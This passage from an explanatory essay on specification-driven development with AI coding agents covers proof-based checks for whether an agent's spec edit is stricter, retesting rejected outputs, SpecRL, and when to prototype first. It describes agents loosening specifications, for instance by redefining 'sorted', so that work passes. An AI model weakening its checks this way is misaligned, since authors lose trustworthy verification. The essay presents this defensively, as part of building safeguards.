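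Suppose an agent changes the sorting specification so that it compares sets instead of multisets. The second proof fails, because the new version accepts [1, 2] as the sorted form of [2, 1, 2] and the old version does not. Changing from sets to multisets would pass, because that makes the specification stricter. Changing the session limit from exactly 30 minutes to exactly 60 would also fail, since the new limit is different but not stricter, and the author would have to approve the change.

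The comparison has to include every definition that the specification uses. Otherwise an agent could leave the line "the output is sorted" unchanged but alter the definition of "sorted". A solver may fail to prove a true statement, in which case a person has to look at the change. A new version that passes can still be wrong, because it may be too strict or keep any looseness in the old version.

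When a proof is too difficult, checking that the specification rejects known wrong outputs can take less work. *SpecRL* uses wrong outputs in training to reward models for writing stricter specifications. A team could also save every wrong output that an author has rejected and test them all again whenever the specification changes. If the new version accepts one, the agent has either loosened the specification or needs to ask the author whether the plan has changed.

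### Specifying less and building first

These safeguards are useful only if the specification is worth protecting, and an author may not know what to write until a first version exists. Several of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied became clearer about what they wanted as they built, and some who had only a vague idea made a prototype first. With a first version, the author can see how the software behaves where the specification has gaps, and reject behaviour they don't want. Building it first also avoids writing and maintaining detailed requirements that turn out to be wrong.

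This argument is stronger now that an agent can produce a first version quickly. The benefit of a long specification is also uncertain. Most practitioners thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit used spec-driven development for months and could not prove it had improved the code.

The main objection is that some mistakes then surface late. Pandey describes an agent that misreads an ambiguous requirement at the start. The code passes the tests and a review, and nobody notices the mistake until the software is in use. A first build reveals such a mistake only if someone who knows what was intended checks the affected behaviour.

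Salesforce's workflow therefore settles open questions before the agent writes code. It separates questions that the existing code or documents can answer from those that need a person's judgement. In a pilot, the agents added a control for disconnecting part of a mobile app from its data. They answered most of the questions themselves and asked a person only whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep its fixed part. The team chose to clear the whole value. This contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft, so the agents corrected the specification and the tests before the code. Pandey's account comes from the company that built the workflow and doesn't compare it with writing the code first, but it shows that a draft specification can improve without a finished program.

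Comparing a specification with existing code can also improve the specification before anyone changes the code. Abdo and Brom describe a case study by Abenhaim in which an agent used this comparison to revise the specification for a large reorganisation 14 times before starting the work.

How much to specify in advance depends partly on who can judge the result. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *What's Easy Now?* that agents do best where they get accurate feedback automatically. For system software such as the storage layer of a database, a precise specification can provide much of that feedback. A website has to be easy for people to use, and only people can judge that. Brooker concludes that specifications will become more important, but the same distinction suggests building early versions of a screen or page, because a written requirement is a poor substitute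 for trying it out.

It also depends on how much a late correction can still fix. If a photo-sharing app rejects a photographer's first 40 MB file, the specification's author can raise the limit the same day. If someone discovers after a year that the software implemented "remove the record" by erasing it, the records that the auditors need are gone.
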